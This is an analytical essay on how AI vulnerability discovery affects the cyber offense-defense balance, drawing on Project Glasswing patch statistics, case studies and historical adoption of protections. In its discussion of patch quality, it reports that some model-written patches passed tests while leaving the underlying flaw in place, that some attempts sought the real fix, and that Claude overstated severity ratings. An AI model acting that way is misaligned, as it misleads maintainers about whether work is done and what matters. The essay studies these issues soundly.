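The offense-defense balance compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. People also use the term for the amount of damage or the likelihood of attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favors. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes as both sides spend more. Their question is relevant to AI because better models let both sides find more flaws for the same money.

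Their model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. A system has N flaws. With enough effort to find A of them, the attacker finds A at random, and the defender independently finds D. For A and D no larger than N, the expected number of zero-days is:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw. If the system has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker expects 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who has by then found most of them.

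In the model, programmers add no new flaws, but real software changes constantly, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Another simplification may make attackers look stronger than they are. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender.

The result also depends on the defender spending more. The defender in the model is everyone with an interest in fixing the system, so a software company can search for flaws on a hospital's behalf. But in the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, even though a hospital only starts remediation at that point.

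To adjust Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for this, let f be the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix on users' machines before an attack. The attacker can then use A × (1 − f × D/N) flaws. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Defender finds as many and fixes all in time | Defender finds as many but fixes 40% in time | Defender finds only two and fixes both in time |
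|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

When both sides find the same number of a system's N flaws, the attacker's advantage peaks once each has found N/(2f) of them. If f is one half or less, that peak is at or beyond N, so finding more flaws never starts to favor the defender. Even if both sides had a model that could find every flaw, attackers would still be better off than if neither side could find any.

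## Where did AI vulnerability-finding get stuck?

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which comes close to a direct test of whether complements hold defensive AI back. The project gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because nobody had strong enough safeguards against its misuse. These organizations build or maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on, and they used the model to search their own code for flaws. In June Anthropic added 150 organizations in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*.

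Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic publishes running counts of the flaws it found, so outsiders can see how far they get toward being fixed. Discoveries rose sharply without a similar rise in the number of people available to handle them. If defenders had mainly lacked the ability to find flaws, fixes should have risen about as fast as discoveries.

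### The route from a suspected flaw to an installed fix

The model found one flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It also built an attack that would let a criminal forge a security certificate and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

A finding like this normally goes first to one of six outside security firms for triage, in which the firm tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report. The maintainers responsible for the project's code then decide whether to fix the flaw and, if so, write and release a patch. wolfSSL's maintainers have released one. The companies that build wolfSSL into their devices still have to include the patch in their own updates, and the devices' owners have to install those updates.

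The counts below come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its open-source work.

| Stage | Who does the work | Flaws that had got this far by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Claude models | 37,966 suspected |
| Triage | Six outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, of which 6,009 were real |
| Report | Anthropic and the firms | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patch | Maintainers | 629 |
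| Installation | Everyone who runs the software | No count |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, so not all of them are vulnerabilities. Some flaws also skip stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

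Flaws pile up in two places. The first is triage, where the firms had reviewed only 17% of the suspected flaws. Anthropic says it also has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. The second is among the maintainers, who had released patches for 12% of the flaws reported to them. Even the 629 patched flaws have only reached the product stage and have not yet reached coverage.

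Discovery itself improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability-finding, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But Anthropic did not have enough people to check what its models were finding, so in October it introduced OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request free scans and do the triage themselves.

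### From May to November

By May 22 Claude had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

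Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and its policy gave maintainers 90 days. It had probably failed to count some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. And the reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

The first reason, that maintainers had only just received the reports, made sense in May, but it cannot explain most of the delay by November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched in May, across all severities. By November 2, all of those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches made by then had fixed flaws from the May group, 967 of those flaws, or 61%, would still have had no patch. Some of the 967 may be duplicates that Anthropic has since dropped from its totals, or bugs that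 maintainers chose not to fix.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, recorded the figures in between. The table combines Garrity's September figures with Anthropic's.

| | May 22 | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws with a released patch | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Claude found about 200 suspected flaws a week between May and September, and maintainers patched about 21. Between September and November, Claude found about 1,500 a week and maintainers patched about 26. Discovery became about seven times faster, while patching sped up by roughly a quarter.

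That is close to what the strong version of the claim predicts, which is that a better supply of discoveries leaves the deployment lag roughly unchanged. The weekly rates are rough because Anthropic updates its counts in batches, and patches for the autumn's findings may arrive later. Still, by the count in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, reports to maintainers more than doubled over the same eight weeks, so triage was not the only thing holding patches back.

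### Were there 217 fixes or 629?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Garrity called this "a staggering failure". Another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed in the ledger, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

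The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws is almost certainly too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the ledger listed 217 flaws as "fixed", while the dashboard counted 629 for which maintainers had released a patch. Garrity had noticed the same discrepancy in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. Over the following weeks, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Garrity also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. An entry does not prove that a patch exists, but the difference also suggests that the ledger records progress late or incompletely.

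The ledger also marks roughly 1,650 findings as duplicates, Anthropic's label for a flaw that matches another of its own findings. Claude reported these bugs more than once, which is wasteful. Garrity of VulnCheck took the duplicates as evidence that other people had found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but a match between two of Anthropic's own findings does not mean that anyone else had found the flaw.

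The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy is partly right. The 94.2% "true positive rate" on the dashboard covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed. It also counts bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, so it overstates the share of reports worth acting on.

The largest objection is that the ledger omits flaws that partners find in their own software and fix privately. In October Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from its open-source scans between April and October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). On those figures, the open-source flaws are about 4% of the total. The 129,000 comes from a survey of some partners and counts discoveries rather than repairs, so it cannot show that partners fixed a larger share. Even so, the ledger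 omits too many flaws to be a fair measure of Glasswing as a whole.

Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products at the end of its articles, and Anthropic sells the models. For open-source software, the better figure is 629 patches out of 5,087 reports, which is low enough to need explaining even without the 217 figure.

### Why faster discovery can do so little

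Suppose it takes 100 days to protect users from a flaw, with 10 days to find it and 90 to remediate it. A model that finds flaws 100 times faster cuts the 10 days to 0.1, so the whole process takes 90.1 days and users are protected about 10% sooner. Halving remediation time instead would cut the total to 55 days.

This treats each flaw separately, but in practice the same few people have to fix them. Suppose 100 valid reports arrive each week and maintainers fix 20. The backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 2,080 after half a year. Even if no more reports arrived, maintainers would need two years to clear it. If discovery doubled in speed and maintainers still fixed 20 a week, the backlog would grow by 180 a week.

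Glasswing's open-source figures are similar to those in this example. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week and the number with patches rose by about 23, so the number of unpatched reports grew by about 126 a week. Some of those reports were not valid.

The danger of a growing backlog is that somebody else will find the same flaws before maintainers fix them. The backlog itself does no harm, since the flaws were in the code before Claude found them, and if maintainers fix the worst ones first, the rest may matter little. But other defenders are already finding the same flaws. The security firm AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published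 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. An attacker with a similar model could also find such flaws, and would not report them.

Anthropic now sees models rediscovering each other's findings more often, and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes the details from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. Anthropic will agree on a longer timetable where a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

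Shorter deadlines could push a software company to assign more people to repairs. They do much less for a volunteer who already spends every free evening on repairs, and publishing an unpatched flaw alerts attackers to it. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

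### Organizations that kept up

Some organizations fixed flaws about as fast as AI could find them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released on April 21.

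The programmer pancake estimates in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) that the fixes took over 100 Mozilla developers roughly two months. That comes to fewer than three fixes each, though the developers presumably had other work too. They also knew the code, had the authority to change it, and had a regular process for testing and releasing new versions. Mozilla had built all of this over many years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

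Microsoft has a similar process on a larger scale. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though "security issue" can cover anything from a dangerous flaw to a misconfigured setting.

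Anthropic's business customers provide a more useful comparison. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In the first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model at finding flaws, so better discovery cannot explain the difference. Anthropic says the main reason is that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on an exchange of private reports. The companies may also have started with the easiest flaws, and because they chose to buy the tool, they were probably more eager than most to use it.

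These cases support the idea that complements determine who benefits from AI vulnerability-finding. A company with staff, authority over its code and a working release process could patch the discovered vulnerabilities within weeks, but most of the open-source projects could not.

### One maintainer and 372 reports

The radare2 project is an exception. Programmers use radare2 to analyze software when they don't have its source code. It has more than a million lines of code, and its maintainer, pancake, works on it mostly alone and as a hobby. In October, pancake had an AI agent fill in the application for OSS Scanner. Two weeks later, pancake received an email with 372 reports.

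Each report came with a way to reproduce the problem and a suggested patch, and pancake tested them and found no false positives. But under radare2's own rules, the project should disclose and fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Meeting that deadline for 372 flaws would have meant disclosing and fixing one about every four minutes, around the clock.

pancake asked for help from NowSecure, the security company where pancake works, and it set aside two weeks of paid time. With several AI coding agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. That is 50 a day for one person, compared with about 26 a week for all the maintainers on Anthropic's dashboard. The agents also looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code, and the original 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. pancake checked each new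 finding by hand.

Two things changed for radare2. An employer paid for the time, which is an ordinary complementary investment, and better models did a large part of the repair work. A volunteer with the same agents but no paid leave might have needed months of evenings, and two weeks of leave would probably not have produced 200 fixes without the agents. The preparation took days, far less time than rebuilding a factory. However, one unusually skilled maintainer who already liked working with AI is not a typical case, and a mistake in radare2 would affect far fewer people than a mistake in Firefox.

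### Are the models bad at writing patches?

If AI can find a flaw but not repair it, part of the delay comes from missing capability rather than missing complements. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested whether AI could repair flaws at the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including Google Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Developers disclosed all six between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes during training.

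The researchers gave the flaws to ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the run, a model had one attempt at a patch, could try again using feedback from a validator, or could explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, sometimes giving the model incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. Both models then graded each patch, and the researchers averaged the grades. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, and the researchers set aside attempts in which a model had tried to look up the real fix.

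A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack and caused no unwanted change in how the program behaved. Before the study, the researchers expected more than 30% of patches to fail or introduce a new flaw. The results were worse, with low success rates for both models. The title of Bressers' *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, puts failures at about half. Many patches closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

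This is good evidence against letting models patch important software unsupervised, but weaker evidence about ordinary flaws. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose real fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code. The six flaws had an average severity of 9.1 out of 10. Some of the prompts were intentionally misleading, and a patch that fixed most of a problem counted as a failure even though a maintainer could have finished the patch in an hour.

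Newer models have not removed the difficulty. In the autumn, pancake found that the patches Anthropic supplied often fixed a symptom instead of its cause, overlooked a design decision, or left similar bugs nearby. But pancake could correct the patches quickly with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, both newer than the models in the 1Password study. This was not a controlled test, and the corrections worked partly because of pancake's judgment.

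Limited model capability explains some of the backlog. If a model could write patches that maintainers could trust without much checking, the 629 would probably be much higher, and the strong version of the claim would be wrong about this stage. But capability does not explain why some organizations did so much better than others. Mozilla and Microsoft had people who could tell when a patch was wrong, but they did not have access to models that wrote perfect patches.

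### Did the flaws deserve fixing?

The low fix rate would be less worrying if maintainers were ignoring reports that did not matter. The best example of such reports comes from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. In May, Anthropic's model produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After hours of checking, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives, and one was an ordinary bug with no security risk.

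A larger batch this autumn did little better. Poireault writes that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen notes that since October 26 curl has asked people to submit low- or medium-severity findings as public issues, because private reports from all sources had become an "avalanche". This saves the maintainers some private correspondence but also lets attackers read the findings.

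Anthropic's reports were very accurate for radare2 but very poor for curl, perhaps because the projects have different kinds of bugs left. The projects may also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. A model can show that an input makes a program crash, but whether that is a security problem depends on whether an attacker could supply the input and on what the maintainers promise users. Experienced maintainers know these things about their own project but often have not written them down. Doing so would be a complementary investment that takes little effort, and it might spare them many of the reports they reject.

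Claude's severity ratings are also too high. According to Garrity, among the flaws for which the ledger gave both Claude's and maintainers' ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who trusted Claude's ratings would have had almost no help deciding what to fix first.

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the public total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. Of the 442 published flaws that credit Anthropic, attackers have exploited two, or 0.45%. Most individual flaws therefore look unimportant, but if the share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, the number that attackers exploit also doubles.

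The exploited share is also weak evidence about unpatched flaws. Most of the 442 are public because somebody has fixed them, and many are only a few months old, so attackers have had less reason and less time to exploit them. If attackers eventually exploited 1.4% of the 4,458 reported flaws that had no patch on November 2, they would exploit about 62. Maintainers could perhaps fix that many in three weeks at their recent pace, but they would need to know in advance which ones attackers would exploit.

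## Which protections spread quickly in the past, and what made the difference?

Even after open-source maintainers patch a flaw, it stays dangerous until users install the patch. Prompt patching and two-factor login have needed no technical advance for many years, so they show how slowly a protection can spread when technical capability is not the obstacle.

The British government surveys businesses every year about two-factor login and security updates. In *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, 40% of businesses used two-factor login, and 32% had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. For *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses in late 2025 on behalf of DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. Two-factor login had risen to 47%. The share with a two-week update policy was 34%, a change too small for DSIT to list among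 the year's increases. That share was 43% in the 2021 edition, so it has fallen over the longer period.

Among large businesses, 90% required two-factor login, compared with 43% of the smallest. Most firms have had little reason to hurry. Among businesses that noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and only about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. That fits Murphy and Stone's explanation of why trailing-edge organizations spend so little on security. But these cost figures omit unnoticed breaches and most of the harm to customers.

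Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches measured how long organizations took to patch a set of flaws that attackers were already using in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network. Organizations fully fixed only 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. Hospital equipment takes far longer, if the 491-day average is right.

Two-factor login spread much faster where one company could switch it on for its users. Google had offered it to ordinary users as an option since 2011. In late 2021 it began enrolling people automatically, and by February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million. Google reported that half as many of these accounts were broken into afterwards. Most users only had to tap a phone they already owned. A small business with its own file server and an old payroll program has no single supplier that can switch on two-factor login for all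 its systems at once.

### Radar before and after the plotting rooms

Britain built a national air defense in about five years. In exercises in 1934, many bombers reached their targets without meeting a fighter, because fighters could not patrol all day. On February 26, 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins detected a bomber about eight miles away by picking up BBC radio signals reflected off it. The Treasury provided about £10,000 for experiments and, that December, £60,000 for the first five coastal stations. The full chain and its communications cost much more.

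Radar could detect approaching aircraft, but people still had to direct fighters to them. Operators telephoned each sighting to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Staff there worked out which reports from neighboring stations described the same aircraft and passed a single track to the plotting tables. The radar faced out to sea, so once the raiders crossed the coast, volunteers in the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear. Commanders chose which squadrons to send, and ground controllers radioed directions to the pilots.

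The Royal Air Force began working out these procedures before it had usable radar. From 1936, pilots and researchers at Biggin Hill practiced interceptions using the kind of position reports they expected radar to provide. An organization that knows roughly what a new capability will do can shorten the deployment lag by rehearsing with a substitute.

The exercises mattered because they exposed problems in how radar was used. In 1937 radar gave encouraging early warning, but the tracks that reached the controllers were poor. In 1938 more stations took part, and they produced more conflicting reports than the staff could reconcile. A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey, concluded that the equipment worked but its operational use fell far short of what was needed. He set scientists to study the operations themselves, which is how operational research got its name. By the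 last prewar exercise, in 1939, which involved about 1,300 aircraft and 33,000 people, warning and control had improved greatly.

If radar became good enough in 1937, the deployment lag was about two years. It would have been longer if Britain had started from nothing. During the First World War, Edward Ashmore had organized London's defenses around observers, telephone lines and a plotting table, so radar supplied better information to a system that officers already understood. Germany also had good radar in 1940 but had not connected it to a comparable system of fighter control.

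Organization could not make up for every weakness in the equipment. When German bombers switched to attacking at night in the autumn of 1940, controllers could often bring a fighter within a few miles of a bomber, which was close enough in daylight but not in the dark. The Royal Air Force had mostly lacked procedures for daytime defense, but at night it lacked the equipment to guide fighters the rest of the way. The defense improved in 1941, as better radar for controllers and for the fighters themselves came into use.

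### The decades behind a five-year success

Radar also came long after Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888 that radio waves bounce off objects. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe use electricity to study how a general-purpose technology changes armed forces, and conclude that its effects are broad, late and often indirect.

Electricity gave the armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better aiming of guns, but not the army-destroying rays that writers in the 1880s and 1890s had expected. It also helped factories mass-produce weapons, an advantage no navy could have bought as a piece of equipment. American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War.

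Even the direct uses took a long time. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people, as hospital security teams do now. Before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, when civilians with similar skills could earn about $100.

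Russia's military had some early expertise in electrical technology, but the lack of a strong electrical industry held it back. Its navy jammed Japanese radio in 1904, and Japan had earlier sent a delegation to learn from Russia's school for electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could follow Russian communications, and they captured 100,000 men. Britain, with far more electrical engineers, used radio effectively during the same war.

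Even if Russia was poorer or worse organized than Britain, that does not seem to explain the whole gap in electrical equipment. Ding and Dafoe test this explanation by comparing the two countries' submarines, which needed a narrower group of specialists, and there Russia came closer to matching Britain. The test is rough because it covers only two countries. Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines, so its weak electrical industry affected its submarines too.

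This history makes it less surprising that radar took only five years. By 1935 Britain had a radio industry, a national telephone network and many people who could repair radio and telephone equipment. A single protection can spread in a few years even when the general-purpose technology it depends on takes decades, as long as most of that time has already passed.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Many old programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so on January 1, 2000 they would have read the year as 1900. A bank might have miscalculated interest, or a hospital might have gotten a patient's age wrong. Everyone knew the date the trouble would start, and no manager could postpone it.

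Fixing the Year 2000 problem resembled the remediation that security teams do. Organizations listed their systems, searched the code for dates, repaired or replaced what they found, and tested the results. Testing often took longer than the repairs. Some tools helped find dates automatically, but people did most of the work, and firms brought back retired programmers to help. Although a few organizations started in the 1980s, most of the work was done between 1995 and 1999.

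The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Owners mostly paid for their own systems, and some of the money went on new computers they would have bought anyway. No single authority ran the repairs, but governments pushed hard for them. President Clinton appointed John Koskinen in 1998 to coordinate the American effort, regulators made public companies disclose their progress, and Congress gave legal protection to firms that shared information about problems and fixes.

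Very little went wrong on the day, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin and other skeptics pointed out that some countries and many small firms prepared little, yet had few serious failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers, and that latecomers benefited from products suppliers had already corrected for more careful customers.

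Some of the Y2K repair work was needed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the experience of countries that prepared little suggests that organizations could have left many unimportant systems alone and repaired only the ones that failed.

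The Year 2000 problem was also easier to organize around than attacks are, because it had one cause and one known date, and it did not change in response to the repairs. An attacker who finds one way in blocked looks for another, and a clinic cannot know in advance when that will happen.

### Encrypting the web

Netscape introduced encryption for web traffic in the mid-1990s, mainly so that people could shop online. The encryption stops anyone between a reader and a website from seeing or altering the data they exchange. Twenty years later, at the end of 2015, Firefox users loaded only about 40% of pages over an encrypted connection. By the end of 2018, the share had risen to about 77%.

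To offer encryption, a website needs a certificate, a small file in which a trusted organization vouches that the site's owner controls its address. Owners used to have to buy one, prove their identity by email or paperwork, install the file by hand, and repeat the process before it expired. Large online shops did this routinely, but for someone running a site about local birds it was a yearly nuisance with no obvious benefit.

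Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, gave certificates away and automated the process of getting and renewing them. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at the site's address. If the file appears, that shows the site controls the address. The program then installs the certificate and later renews it automatically. Web hosting companies could run the program for all their customers, many of whom never noticed the change.

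By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for more than 220 million domain names. It planned to spend $3.6 million that year, with 13 full-time staff and funding from sponsors and donors. Without it, the owners of those domains would have spent far more in fees and their own time.

Browser makers also gave site owners a reason to encrypt. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Nobody can say precisely how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the free certificates. Google had also favored encrypted sites slightly in its search results since 2014, and the network company Cloudflare had started offering free encryption the same year. The share of page loads counts popular sites more heavily, so it probably overstates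 adoption among small sites.

Encryption had been good enough for years, so better encryption does not explain the sudden rise. A few organizations built the missing complement once, in software, for everybody, which fits the strong version of the claim. But certificates are unusually well suited to this approach, because a program can check immediately whether one works, and a mistake usually does no worse than make a website unreachable for an hour. A mistaken update to an infusion pump could injure a patient.

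### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing problems from an outside audit. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could yet show how to exploit this. Every fix the security team considered had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus, and few people understood that part of the code, so the work stalled and restarted for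 months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

The hesitation ended when AI-assisted research showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server. The security firm Calif, which had begun auditing PHP on July 30 through an OpenAI program, reported this on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Fixing it then became the top priority. People worked on every patch themselves, and the release came 71 days later. The Foundation had set up a new security team in May and hired another developer in July, and it says it could not otherwise have kept several people on the problem full time.

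Better discovery shortened a delay here, which the strong version does not predict. It proved that the danger was real, which led people who had been unable to agree on a fix to agree on one. But they needed money and staff to carry it out, and the Foundation had begun hiring before it knew how urgent the problem was.

The largest hosting companies privately received fixes for the PHP flaws before the public release (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and the maintainers released the fixes the next day. Security agencies told operators to patch at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). Government agencies across Europe took websites down as a precaution (Censys, *PHP2Shell*).

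Many smaller operators had more basic problems. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had installed. Nine years earlier, Equifax had also lacked an inventory of the software it ran.

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, before the fix was out, and large-scale attacks followed soon after its release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The leak on October 20 came too late to explain the first attempts. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

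Still, the attacks had little detectable effect. Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had joined in by October 23, but that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers leave exposed to attract intruders, but of no real breaches. Sanabria also thought none of the public attack programs worked, although Kelly had reported a working one.

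Whittaker thinks that giving the big hosts a head start on the emergency patching probably prevented a lot of break-ins. But millions of websites and servers were still unpatched on October 30. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and office appliances whose owners may never have heard of it. If most of those machines came through unharmed, it was because the attack was difficult. Some intruders may also have got in unnoticed.

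Six weeks after the release, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria, much as people asked about the Year 2000 problem. A prevented disaster and a false alarm look alike afterwards unless somebody compares the machines that got the fix with similar machines that did not. Speed also had a drawback. One of the seven critical vulnerabilities that the maintainers patched on November 19 needed a patch because an October fix had been incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

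### What the fast cases had in common

| Protection | Time taken | Deadline or visible threat | Single authority | Who did the integration | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching in UK businesses | 34% had a policy in late 2025 | Rarely | No | Mostly each business | Each business |
| Two-factor login in UK businesses | 47% in late 2025 | Rarely | No | Each business or its IT supplier | Each business |
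| Two-factor login on Google accounts | Months, after ten years as an option | No | Google | Google, automatically | Google |
| British air defense | 1935 to 1940 | German bombers | Fighter Command | The air force and its scientists | Taxpayers |
| Year 2000 repairs | Mostly 1995 to 1999 | A fixed date | No, but governments coordinated | Owners and suppliers | Mostly owners |
| Web encryption | About three years, after twenty slow ones | Browser warnings | No, but a few browser makers had great influence | Let's Encrypt and hosts, automatically | Sponsors, donors and hosts |
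| PHP fixes | 71 days to release, with many servers still unpatched | A proven attack, then a leak | For the release, but not for installation | Big hosts for their customers, others for themselves | The Foundation's funders and server operators |
| Military electrification | Decades | War, from time to time | Yes | Armed forces, relying on civilian industry | Taxpayers |

A single authority was neither necessary nor enough for fast adoption. The web became encrypted without one, while the US Navy, which had a clear chain of command, took 15 years to integrate radio because the people in command objected.

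Two kinds of fast case stand out. In the air defense and the Year 2000 repairs, the threat was so obvious that organizations paid for a lot of laborious work. With Google accounts and web certificates, someone else automated the work, so even people with little motive to protect themselves were protected. UK businesses deciding whether to patch promptly have mostly had neither a strong motive nor a supplier who does everything for them. The PHP fixes fall in between, since customers of a large host could be protected without doing anything, while anyone with a forgotten old server had to find it first.

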